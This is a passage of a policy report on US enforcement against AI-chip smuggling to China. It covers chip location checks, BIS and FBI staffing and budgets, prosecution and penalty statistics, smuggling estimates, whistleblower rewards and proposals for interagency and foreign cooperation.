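Location data would mostly give investigators leads. If 500 chips that a Malaysian company bought in March stopped responding to location checks in May, BIS would know which serial numbers to ask about, and the manufacturer's sales records would identify the first buyer. Agents could then trace the chips from that buyer onward. Without such data, officials may not learn that chips are missing until a competitor or an unhappy employee calls them.

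If a chip didn't respond to a location check, that would also be a good reason for an end-use check, and the inspector would know which machines to ask to see. In the United States, the results of location checks could help agents persuade a judge to approve a search warrant, especially alongside evidence of suspicious payments or false shipping papers.

The replies might also serve as evidence at trial. A signed reply ties a particular chip to a particular time, and a fast reply to a landmark server in Hong Kong would place the chip close to that city. The defence would ask about error rates and who controlled the server, so prosecutors would need an expert witness and well-kept records. The fact that a chip stopped replying would prove little, since the chip may be broken or in storage.

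Even perfect location data would not identify the person using a chip. The chips that INF Tech used from Shanghai were in Indonesia, where they were supposed to be, and would have passed any location check. To catch remote users, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power each cloud provider supplies to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

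The location data also would not show who moved a chip or whether that person knew it was illegal. A suspect in Shenzhen would still be out of reach, as Chang and Shao are now.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

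Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation isn't the best evidence. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, as he had said. Nvidia's decision to use delay measurements in its own product is stronger evidence. It is now hard to defend the claim that location checks are infeasible, though calling them untested is still partly fair.

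Nvidia also warned in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would give hackers a way in. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to ask whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Foreign buyers may well hesitate to buy chips that communicate with an American server, and some could turn to Huawei.

A delay check, however, only requires the chip to sign a number and return it, so it does not need a kill switch. Avellar and Grunewald recommend limiting the signing software's connection to the rest of the chip, which would reduce the damage if someone found a flaw in the software. Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The security objection is much stronger against that idea, because a mistake or a stolen key could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's.

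The privacy risk depends on what the software collects besides the timing of replies. Timing reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing, but server data can show how many chips a company has and how hard it is using them. A cloud company might not want Nvidia, and especially the US government, to know that. Commerce could limit the required data to the chip's identity, the time and the result of the location check. An audit would be the obvious alternative for a military laboratory or another site that keeps its computers off the internet.

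Cost is the weakest objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, the first year would cost about as much as 48 of Earthmade's servers. These estimates exclude customers' costs and the salaries of the officials who follow up on alarms.

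False alarms could be the more serious problem. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults, or more than one a day. These chips would stop responding to location checks even though no one had smuggled them. Owners would have to report replacements promptly, and BIS would do better to look for large groups of chips that disappear together than to investigate every missing chip.

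A determined smuggler may also try to interfere with the checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing more landmarks near high-risk countries. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs, since no system can be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, and it is reasonable for chip smuggling because BIS can send someone to look when the signs appear.

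Trade associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before the government requires it, but nobody can do that without deploying it widely. Nvidia could use Fleet Intelligence to resolve this problem by publishing how often the system loses contact with a chip that hasn't moved and how often it places one in the wrong country.

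## Staff, money and results

Location checks would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more leads, but its agents already have more than they can follow up. In 2025 each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). An agent who worked 2,000 hours a year and ignored the leads could spend about 77 hours, or two weeks, on each case. The undercover operation in New Jersey alone ran from 12 to 28 May 2025 and needed several agents.

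BIS published those figures while asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the workload. Still, its enforcement unit had only 299 funded positions in fiscal 2026, including analysts and support staff. The unit covers every product BIS controls, from aircraft parts to AI chips.

### What BIS asked for and what it got

The federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

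| | 2024 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |

The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the under secretary's July testimony to Congress (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026), and the enacted total for 2026 comes from the House Appropriations Committee. The table omits fiscal 2025 because the bureau's budget stayed at $191 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025).

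For 2026, Congress approved $44 million of the $112 million increase that the administration wanted for BIS. This was a gain after a bad start to 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025), most of the agency's senior leaders were forced into early retirement in the first two months of the Trump administration, and BIS could not use $20 million of its appropriated money.

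The House bill would give BIS the full $450 million requested for 2027, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. A November draft of the Senate bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give it $414 million. Neither bill had become law by early December. The government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Cole's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), and stopgaps generally keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level.

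BIS might struggle to spend so much money well. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found in 2025 that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and planned its staffing one year at a time. The request would more than double the enforcement unit in one year, and new agents need training before they can run an undercover operation.

BIS has 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and wants 65. Congress has already provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Export control officers carry out many of the end-use checks. Current yearly figures are hard to find, both for all checks and for those involving AI chips. If each of the 25 officials did one check a week for 50 weeks, they would do 1,250 a year for all controlled goods in all countries, while Megaspeed alone may have bought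 as many as 17,000 servers.

### FBI, HSI and Justice Department staff

There seems to be no public figure for how many people at the FBI, HSI or the Justice Department work on export cases. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $11.5 billion for the FBI, with no separate amount for export controls. That is about 28 times what it proposes for BIS. The FBI could easily spare a few dozen more agents for chip cases, but many of its agents have had other work since 2025.

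In September 2025, 6,500 FBI personnel spent at least an hour a day on immigration, according to an analyst quoted by The Intercept (2026). Before January 2025, the bureau had assigned 279 people to such cases, according to The New Republic's *Trump's FBI Reassigned a Quarter of Entire Agency onto Immigration*. The 6,500 did not necessarily leave their old jobs. If each spent only one hour a day on immigration, their combined time would equal that of about 810 people working eight-hour days, though the real figure was probably higher.

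The Daily Herald reported that Senator Mark Warner had obtained data showing almost a quarter of FBI agents working on immigration enforcement. Some had been pulled from counterintelligence, the staff who would otherwise handle chip cases.

The bureau moved some people back after American strikes on Iran in June 2025, telling counterintelligence, cyber and counterterrorism agents to return to their core duties, according to an NBC report cited by Neavling in *FBI Shifts Focus Back to Counterterrorism Amid Iran Threats*. *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism* (Faulders, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reported that the plan could affect thousands of agents. But the count of 6,500 dates from three months later, and a letter published by Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cites a December 2025 report that China specialists were still taking turns on immigration work.

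The FBI disputes that its counterintelligence work has suffered. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation" and that counterintelligence arrests rose 35 percent in 2025. That figure isn't limited to export cases, so chip investigations could have risen or fallen.

A shortage of prosecutors may matter more. The Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which oversees chip prosecutions, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Niskanen Center's *The impact of reassigning 6700 federal workers to immigration*. HSI is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, so it presumably faces at least as much pressure as the FBI to put agents on immigration cases.

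### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

In their joint statement on Megaspeed in November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under Trump. The departments did not list the defendants, but the public cases add up to 17 if Hsu's company counts as one.

| Case | First announced | Defendants |
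|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | 2 |
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 4 |
| Houston | December 2025 | 3 people and Hao Global |
| Supermicro | March 2026 | 3 |
| Thai front companies | March 2026 | 3 |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | 1 |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts only 11 people in four cases, because it leaves out ALX, the Thai case and Hao Global. It puts the diverted goods at about $974 million, while the departments said "billions of dollars' worth". Most of that gap comes from the Supermicro case, where Dennis used the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China and the departments presumably used the full $2.5 billion. His total also adds Janford's wire transfers to the value of other people's servers.

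The departments' count was therefore accurate in November, and the December charges against Shuwei Shao bring it to 18. It includes everyone charged, whether or not they were convicted. At least three of the defendants have pleaded guilty (Hsu, his company and the broker Sun), and Chang is a fugitive. In the Thai case, according to Gerut, the defendants tried to order 750 servers for $170 million and later another 500, but both deals failed and those chips never moved.

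The number is also a poor measure of one administration's effort. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut, said most export investigations take years, so some of these cases may rest on work done under Biden. A count of charges also leaves out the inquiries that sources told CBS News had "died inside Commerce".

### Where the fines came from

The joint statement also said that penalties had risen eighteen-fold "over the Biden administration". The figure seems to come from Kessler, who told Congress that BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. That is a twenty-fold increase, but it compares only two years, and penalties were low in 2024.

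In April 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei. The fine remains the bureau's largest stand-alone penalty. The 2025 total would be at most 8 percent higher than the 2023 total.

Officials have published several other totals, and two settlements account for much of the money.

| Total | Period | What it includes | Share from the two settlements |
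|---|---|---|---|
| $324 million | 2025 | "Total monetary penalties" | Cadence, 29% |
| $278 million | Fiscal 2025 | Penalties, forfeitures and restitution | Cadence, 34% |
| $258 million | October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | Civil penalties | Applied Materials, 98% |
| $420 million | 12 months to May 2026 | Penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China | Both, 83% |

The second total is the sum of figures Peters (2026) gave Congress. The third comes from Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) and the fourth from Gerut. For Cadence, the shares count only the $95 million it owed BIS, not the fines and forfeitures it also agreed to pay the Justice Department.

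Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, illegally shipped $126 million worth of them to China through a Korean subsidiary. BIS fined it $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the shipments' value. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, admitted that employees had passed design technology to a Chinese university. The US government says the university builds supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions.

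Both cases matter for export controls because China could use such tools to make its own AI chips. But they involved established companies selling their own products, and investigators didn't have to find a hidden warehouse, so the fines don't show progress against chip smugglers.

The $324 million total for 2025 probably includes criminal fines and forfeitures, which depend on prosecutors and courts, as well as BIS's administrative penalties. Kessler also said that by July 2026 the bureau had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. If the whole $324 million were administrative, the 2026 figure would be about $650 million, but the two large recent cases he mentioned, the settlements with Applied Materials and Bosch, total only $288 million.

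Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves because agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million and generated $278 million, a ratio of 3.2. But that ratio is an average dominated by a few huge settlements. Without the Applied Materials settlement, BIS would have collected about $6 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, compared with a unit budget of about $66 million for that period.

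Judging agents by the money they bring in would also push them toward the wrong targets. A large company can pay a nine-figure fine and has lawyers to negotiate one, but Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the US attorney in Houston. A chip smuggling case can be well worth bringing even if it never brings in enough to cover the agents' salaries.

### How many chips get through

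The most detailed recent estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that smugglers had sent China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures measure processing power, and a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than two H100s, so the estimate in actual chips is lower, about 466,000.

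Epoch reached its figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the public allegations in indictments and news investigations, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

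The second method estimates sales by dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists have interviewed dealers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total is about 700,000 chips. Epoch ran both models many times with random values from these ranges and combined the results.

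The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are similar in size but not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's method for counting dealers.

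Epoch's list includes four cases that American prosecutors have brought. It credits Supermicro with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, Hao Global with 1,776, ALX Solutions with 1,600 and Janford with 126. As a share of the central estimate, that is:

(141,000 + 1,776 + 1,600 + 126) / 660,000 ≈ 22%

The share would be 50 percent at one end of Epoch's range and 9 percent at the other. Even that range is too narrow, because about 98 percent of the chips in the calculation come from the Supermicro case. The 141,000 figure covers all $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case, but in Epoch's model as few as half of them may have gone to China, which would cut the share to 11 percent. If only the $510 million worth went to China, the case would account for about 29,000 H100-equivalents and the share would fall to 5 percent.

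Newer charges would raise the share. Prosecutors charged Earthmade's owner after Epoch published its report, and the December indictment now covers some of Megaspeed's alleged purchases. Epoch lists Megaspeed separately, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and says it appears to be a different company from the Supermicro customer in the March indictment.

The calculation is also partly circular. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggled chips come to light and used this guess to estimate the total. The known cases' 22 percent share of that total is therefore best read as a restatement of the guess and doesn't confirm it.

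### Signs that a network is in trouble

Arrests may rise because agents are catching a larger share of smugglers, or because there are more smugglers to catch. A rise in seizures would be ambiguous for the same reason, and seizures so far have been small. The shipments that agents stopped in the Houston and Tampa cases held roughly 1,200 chips, assuming eight per server or baseboard, which is fewer than three for every thousand that Epoch estimates reached China.

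Street prices would be more informative. Smugglers charge extra for the risk they take, and the size of that markup shows how much seizure they can tolerate. If a smuggler pays *c* for a chip and sells it for *p*, and has no other costs, he breaks even when he loses this fraction of his chips:

1 − *c*/*p*

In one deal on Epoch's list, chips with a list price of $180 million sold for $230 million. In another, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. If the smugglers paid list price, they could have lost 22 percent of their chips in the first deal and 51 percent in the second before losing money. Shipping and bribes would lower these figures, but not to anywhere near the share that agents have seized. Seizures alone are therefore unlikely to make smuggling unprofitable. The threat of prison could deter smugglers more, at least those who live where American agents can arrest them.

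If enforcement is working, the markup should grow. It could also grow because Chinese companies want more chips, or shrink because they can buy H200s legally or get better chips from Huawei. To tell these causes apart, analysts would need to know how many chips are being sold. Higher prices suggest that smugglers are having trouble getting stock if sales are falling, and that demand is stronger if sales are rising.

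In July 2025, the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found dealers openly advertising restricted chips on Chinese social media. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said, "There's no shortage." BIS had already stopped the Atlanta and New Jersey shipments, but nearly all the arrests came later, so the report is most useful as a baseline for measuring later changes.

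Delivery times are another good sign. A dealer who could deliver in two weeks last year and now needs three months has probably lost a supplier or a route. So has one who suddenly wants full payment in advance, though he may just have had a bad customer. Undercover buyers can ask for new quotes to compare with old ones in messages on seized phones.

Whether a network re-forms is the hardest result to determine. Hao Global arranged another pickup from Lenovo 18 days after agents stopped its shipment in Atlanta, so that seizure barely interrupted the scheme. Investigators could check six months and a year after an arrest whether the same buyers, freight agents or bank accounts had reappeared behind a new company. If the buyers in Shenzhen found another American supplier within weeks, Hsu's conviction removed one man but left the demand and most of the route in place.

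Buyers can also switch methods. Epoch's estimate leaves out Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, so smuggling could fall simply because renting is easier. The November 2026 rule makes renting harder, and some of those customers may turn to smugglers instead. A rise in smuggling in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove that investigators have become less effective.

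## What a sustained enforcement priority would involve

Officials already call chip smuggling a priority. In March 2026, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said export violations were among the bureau's highest priorities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that enforcement mattered more than new rules or Entity List additions, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026).

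Such statements are easy to make and easy to drop. A sustained priority would survive a new commerce secretary, a crisis elsewhere or an awkward case against a big customer. In practice that means arrangements an outsider could check:

| Arrangement | How to tell whether it exists | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned agents and prosecutors | Managers need a written decision to move them to other work | No public count for chip cases |
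| Multi-year money | Funding lasts at least three years | BIS depends on yearly funding bills |
| A named lead | One official answers for results at every agency | Nobody publicly named |
| Shared data | Agents can search other agencies' filings, licences and case records | Agencies mainly check for overlapping targets |
| Targets for disruption | A list of networks, with dates for checking whether each still works | None public |
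| Protection from interference | Superiors give written reasons for pausing or closing a case | No such rule public |

Protecting cases from interference would cost almost nothing. Commerce could require anyone who orders agents to pause, narrow or close a case to give the order and the reason in writing, with a copy to the department's inspector general. Supervisors often close weak cases, and a one-line reason such as "no evidence the servers left Malaysia" would be enough. The sources who told CBS News that cases "died inside Commerce" may be wrong about why, but under this rule someone could check the written record.

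### Agents, overseas officers and steady money

The Commerce Department plans mainly to hire people. For fiscal 2027 it asked for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million, Roll Call reported. That is about $485,000 per person, so it presumably covers training and equipment as well as pay. The request would not add staff to the Justice Department's export section, which has lost a third of its staff. If BIS gets its agents and Justice gets no more prosecutors, prosecutors will take longer to file charges after an investigation is finished.

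Posting officers abroad may be a better use of money than hiring agents at home. In September 2024 BIS had about 11 officers overseas and sometimes sent agents from the United States to do end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). It now has 25 enforcement officials abroad and wants 65. An agent who flies in for three days sees what the owner has prepared, but an officer who lives in Singapore can go back the following week. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* adds that staff abroad can coordinate with foreign governments, which matters most when goods pass through a third country.

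Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full $450 million request wouldn't close BIS's resource gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet. BIS should assign the auditors itself instead of letting companies pick them, because the Supermicro case involved a "friendly" auditor.

Hiring also makes little sense if the funding may end after a year, since an agent who starts in 2027 may not finish a big case until 2029. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* raised an idea from the House Foreign Affairs Committee to charge a modest fee for some licence applications so that the budget grows with demand. But if exporters paid $1,000 for each of 40,000 applications, BIS would collect only $40 million, less than a tenth of its budget request. Congress could more simply let the bureau spend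 each year's money over several years.

### Finding a shipment in the data

Maxwell Roberts, who writes for the AI hardware newsletter *The Substrate*, argued in February 2026 that BIS should build a "lean, mean, data-driven enforcement machine". CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, an older study, found BIS analysts working mainly with Google searches, Excel, and databases that routinely crashed. It estimated that "relatively modest investments" could make each analyst five to ten times more productive.

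That estimate is untested, but Avellar and Grunewald still describe the bureau's technology as outdated. In a May 2026 letter, Sen. Jim Banks asked Kessler about his plans to use commercial data and open-source intelligence tools (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026).

Better tools might catch false declarations like those in the Houston case, where agents took two months to find that shipments had been falsely declared as "adapters". The blank classification codes were a warning sign, but many honest exporters also fill in forms badly.

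Suppose exporters send 100,000 shipments of computer equipment a year and 100 of them contain smuggled chips. A computer check flags 90 percent of the smuggled shipments and 2 percent of the honest ones. Agents would get 90 real cases and 1,998 false alarms, so only about one in 23 flagged shipments would contain smuggled chips. Now suppose analysts add a second sign, such as a recent payment from China to a brand-new company, which appears in 80 percent of the real cases and 3 percent of the false alarms. That leaves 72 real cases and about 60 false alarms, which agents could work through.

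The numbers are invented, and real warning signs overlap more than these do. But the second sign has to come from outside the export filing, such as from bank records or a company register, so sharing data between agencies would probably help more than a better algorithm.

American filings also cover goods only as far as the first foreign port. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the bureau would benefit from more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). Malaysia should have some of this information because it has a permit rule for American AI chips. Smugglers won't apply for permits, but an inspector should visit a company that imported 1,000 servers, asked for no permits and has a data centre with room for only 200.

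### Paying people who know

Warehouse workers may know more about a shipment than any database records. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report what they know. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had sent its own version to the full House in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The bill would cover export violations generally, though the House text, Office of Rep. Kean's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, describes AI chips as a special concern. News coverage of the December defence bill doesn't list the act among the export measures added there.

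BIS would run a secure reporting platform. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The programme would be modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has helped bring in more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. The think tank expects the BIS programme, like the SEC's, to pay for itself through fines, so Congress would not need to appropriate new money.

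At those rates, an employee who had reported Applied Materials could have received between $25 million and $76 million from its $252 million fine. A worker who reported Hao Global might have received almost nothing, because the company had virtually no assets to pay a fine with. So the rewards would attract people inside large companies much more than the engineer in New Jersey who suspected that relabelling boards was "not a good thing". Congress could fix this by also paying rewards out of forfeited chips and cash. A 10% reward from the $50 million seized in the Houston case would have been $5 million.

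Insiders would be valuable because investigators often learn about diversion too late. According to Lawfare, TSMC did not report that it had made chips for Huawei until TechInsights, an outside research firm, found one, and by then millions had reached China. Someone at the shell company that placed the orders probably knew much earlier, though an employee in China would take a serious risk by telling the US government.

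The bill could also protect cases from interference by requiring BIS to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days. BIS would have to update the whistleblower every 30 days, so someone outside the department would notice if a case stalled. BIS would still decide which reports were credible, and it would need people to investigate them. At the current average of 26 cases per agent, 520 credible reports a year would fully occupy 20 agents.

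### Lessons from the Trade Fraud Task Force

A standing team from the FBI, Commerce and HSI would put agents and prosecutors on chip cases full time. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, created in 2023, came close to this, but nobody outside the government seems to know whether it still operates. A newer task force is a better comparison.

The Justice Department and Homeland Security launched the Trade Fraud Task Force in August 2025 to pursue people who lie to customs about imports, often to avoid tariffs. By July 2026 the task force had passed $1 billion in "recoveries, penalties, forfeitures, and publicly charged losses", according to the IRS's *Trade Fraud Task Force surpasses $1 billion in recoveries and charged losses* (2026). The Justice Department then created a permanent Global Trade & Commerce Enforcement Section.

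The $1 billion total is a less reliable measure of the task force's work than it sounds. "Charged losses" are amounts that prosecutors say the government lost, and a court may never order anyone to pay them. The Perfectus Aluminum settlement alone was worth $549.5 million, about half of the total. Some of the work must also have begun before the task force existed. A $54 million settlement with Ceratizit USA came four months after the launch, and one of the jewellery cases announced in July concerns imports that ended in 2021.

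The Trade Fraud Task Force's organisation is more instructive than the amount it has seized. Thirty-five US attorneys' offices take part, led by the one in Chicago. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Trade Fraud Task Force seizes over US$1 billion* lists staff from four parts of the Justice Department as well as HSI and CBP, and describes the new section as the central coordinator. A permanent section would be worth copying because it has a chief and staff whose jobs don't depend on this year's initiative.

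Some of the methods would too. Tariff cheats and chip smugglers both use false labels, false declarations and detours through third countries. At the July announcement, CBP stressed its use of data to trace where products really came from, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Trade Fraud Task Force Surpasses $1 Billion in Recoveries*. The task force has also pursued buyers further down the supply chain. Boise Cascade, which did not import the plywood in its case, paid $6.3 million after prosecutors accused it of wilful blindness to where the wood came from.

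Chip smuggling cases would lack the main source of money in tariff fraud cases. An importer who lies about a product's origin usually owes the government a tariff. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue for three times what it lost, and a private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share. A smuggler who exports an H100 owes no tariff, so the government has no lost revenue to sue for. Chip cases would need the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to have a similar source of money.

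Importers are also easier to collect from, because they generally have goods, customers and bank accounts in the United States, while a chip buyer in Shenzhen may have none of these. Unlike a chip team, the task force can also sensibly measure its results in dollars, because unpaid tariffs are much of the harm it was set up to stop.

Neither BIS nor the FBI is among the task force's listed partners, and chip cases need both. The National Security Division's export section would be the natural lead for a dedicated chip team, with one US attorney's office in charge of the court work and a BIS specialist on the team for licence determinations. If each member cost as much as one of the new BIS hires, a team of 60 would cost about $29 million a year. The government doesn't seem to have announced such a team. Until it does, chip cases will compete with tariff cases for the same HSI and CBP staff.

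### Prosecuting people and disrupting networks

A prosecutor tries to prove what one person did and knew, while someone trying to disrupt a network wants to stop the flow of chips, whether or not anyone goes to prison. These aims are often compatible, but they can call for different decisions. For example, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade's owner but no action against the two Malaysian shipping companies that allegedly paid him more than $176 million.

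| Part of the network | What officials can do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers and front companies | Bring charges, issue denial orders, add them to the Entity List | They can reopen under another name |
| Freight firms | Hold cargo, subpoena records, bar them from handling controlled goods | Many carry sealed boxes in good faith |
| Money channels | Trace and forfeit funds, warn banks about linked accounts | Payments may pass only through foreign banks |
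| Suppliers | Ask them to stop selling, impose civil penalties | They may have believed a false customer |

Suppliers are probably the hardest part of a smuggling operation to replace. Nvidia's AI chips have only a few major distributors, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but many small resellers worldwide below them. Telling a few distributors and server makers about a suspicious buyer is much easier than finding every reseller who might serve him next.

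BIS could also be tougher on suppliers. It can fine a company for most violations without proving intent, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so unless the company clearly knew what was happening, according to Lawfare. Since 1996, the export rules have counted a supplier's awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said on 8 December that American companies "must do better than NVIDIA" at checking their customers, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

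Suppliers also have reason to report their own violations. Bosch disclosed its illegal shipments to Huawei and agreed to a penalty of half their value, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The goods may explain part of that difference, since Bosch sold sensors and car software and Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines. If whistleblower rewards become law, companies will have another reason to confess before an employee reports them.

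One lead could help the government both prosecute smuggling and disrupt it. For example, a bank might report that a company in Hong Kong has wired $1.5 million to a Texas firm with no employees.

1. The team checks whether another agency is already investigating, and BIS checks whether anyone has a licence.
2. Agents follow the money to the server maker. Its order records give them serial numbers and the name of the supposed customer.
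3. The team lists everyone who handles the chips or the money, and decides whom to charge and whom simply to cut off.
4. Agents let the servers reach a warehouse in the United States and watch who comes to relabel them. This is the evidence that prosecutors need to show knowledge.
5. On a single day, agents make arrests and hold the goods. BIS issues temporary denial orders and warns the main distributors, and police in Singapore are asked to look at the next warehouse on the route.
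6. Six months later, someone checks whether the network has re-formed.

Agents will find it difficult to decide how long to wait before the fifth step, because they lose evidence if they move early and may lose chips if they wait. In the Houston case, the network had papers for a shipment to Hong Kong in March 2025, between the stops in Atlanta and New Jersey. A team could agree on a limit at the start, such as ending the operation before any controlled chip leaves the country.

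The team also has to be careful about how it collects records, because prosecutors generally can't pass grand jury evidence to BIS for a civil penalty without a judge's permission. If BIS has its own civil case, it should use its own subpoenas to get the records. But courts object when a civil inquiry is only a cover for a criminal one, so BIS must have a real civil purpose.

Such a team would need to choose its targets. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. These would make a manageable first list, though some may overlap with the networks that prosecutors have already charged.

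### Reaching the foreign half of a network

The Entity List is often the quickest tool against buyers and brokers outside the United States. It takes few resources to use, but officials have used it slowly. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kessler why BIS hadn't added more companies. The committee that decides on listings is supposed to vote within 30 days, but the clock starts only when its chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates a proposal. Starting the clock when any department submits a proposal would remove that source of delay.

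BIS has also tried to stop listed companies from using subsidiaries to evade export controls. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically covered any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, including, for example, a joint subsidiary in which two listed companies held 30 and 25 percent. BIS then paused the rule, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* still described it as paused in mid-2026. Reinstating it would spare officials from listing every subsidiary by name, but it would be less effective against smugglers who register new companies in a relative's name.

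American agents would still need help from Singapore and Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald say tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, described in the Department of Justice statement, shows such cooperation is possible. A standing agreement could set deadlines for sharing evidence in both directions, let officers make joint visits at short notice, and allow either side to hold a suspicious shipment for a few days. It would cost little. No such agreement on AI chips seems to be public.

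Since November, most advanced chips going to Singapore and Malaysia have needed a licence, so the United States can now offer to make licences easier to get in exchange for records and inspections. It made a similar deal with the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026, BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without licences, citing the country's investments in the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. Dropping licences altogether for Singapore or Malaysia would be a mistake, because the applications are one of the few records of who is buying the chips.

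### Displacement and other costs

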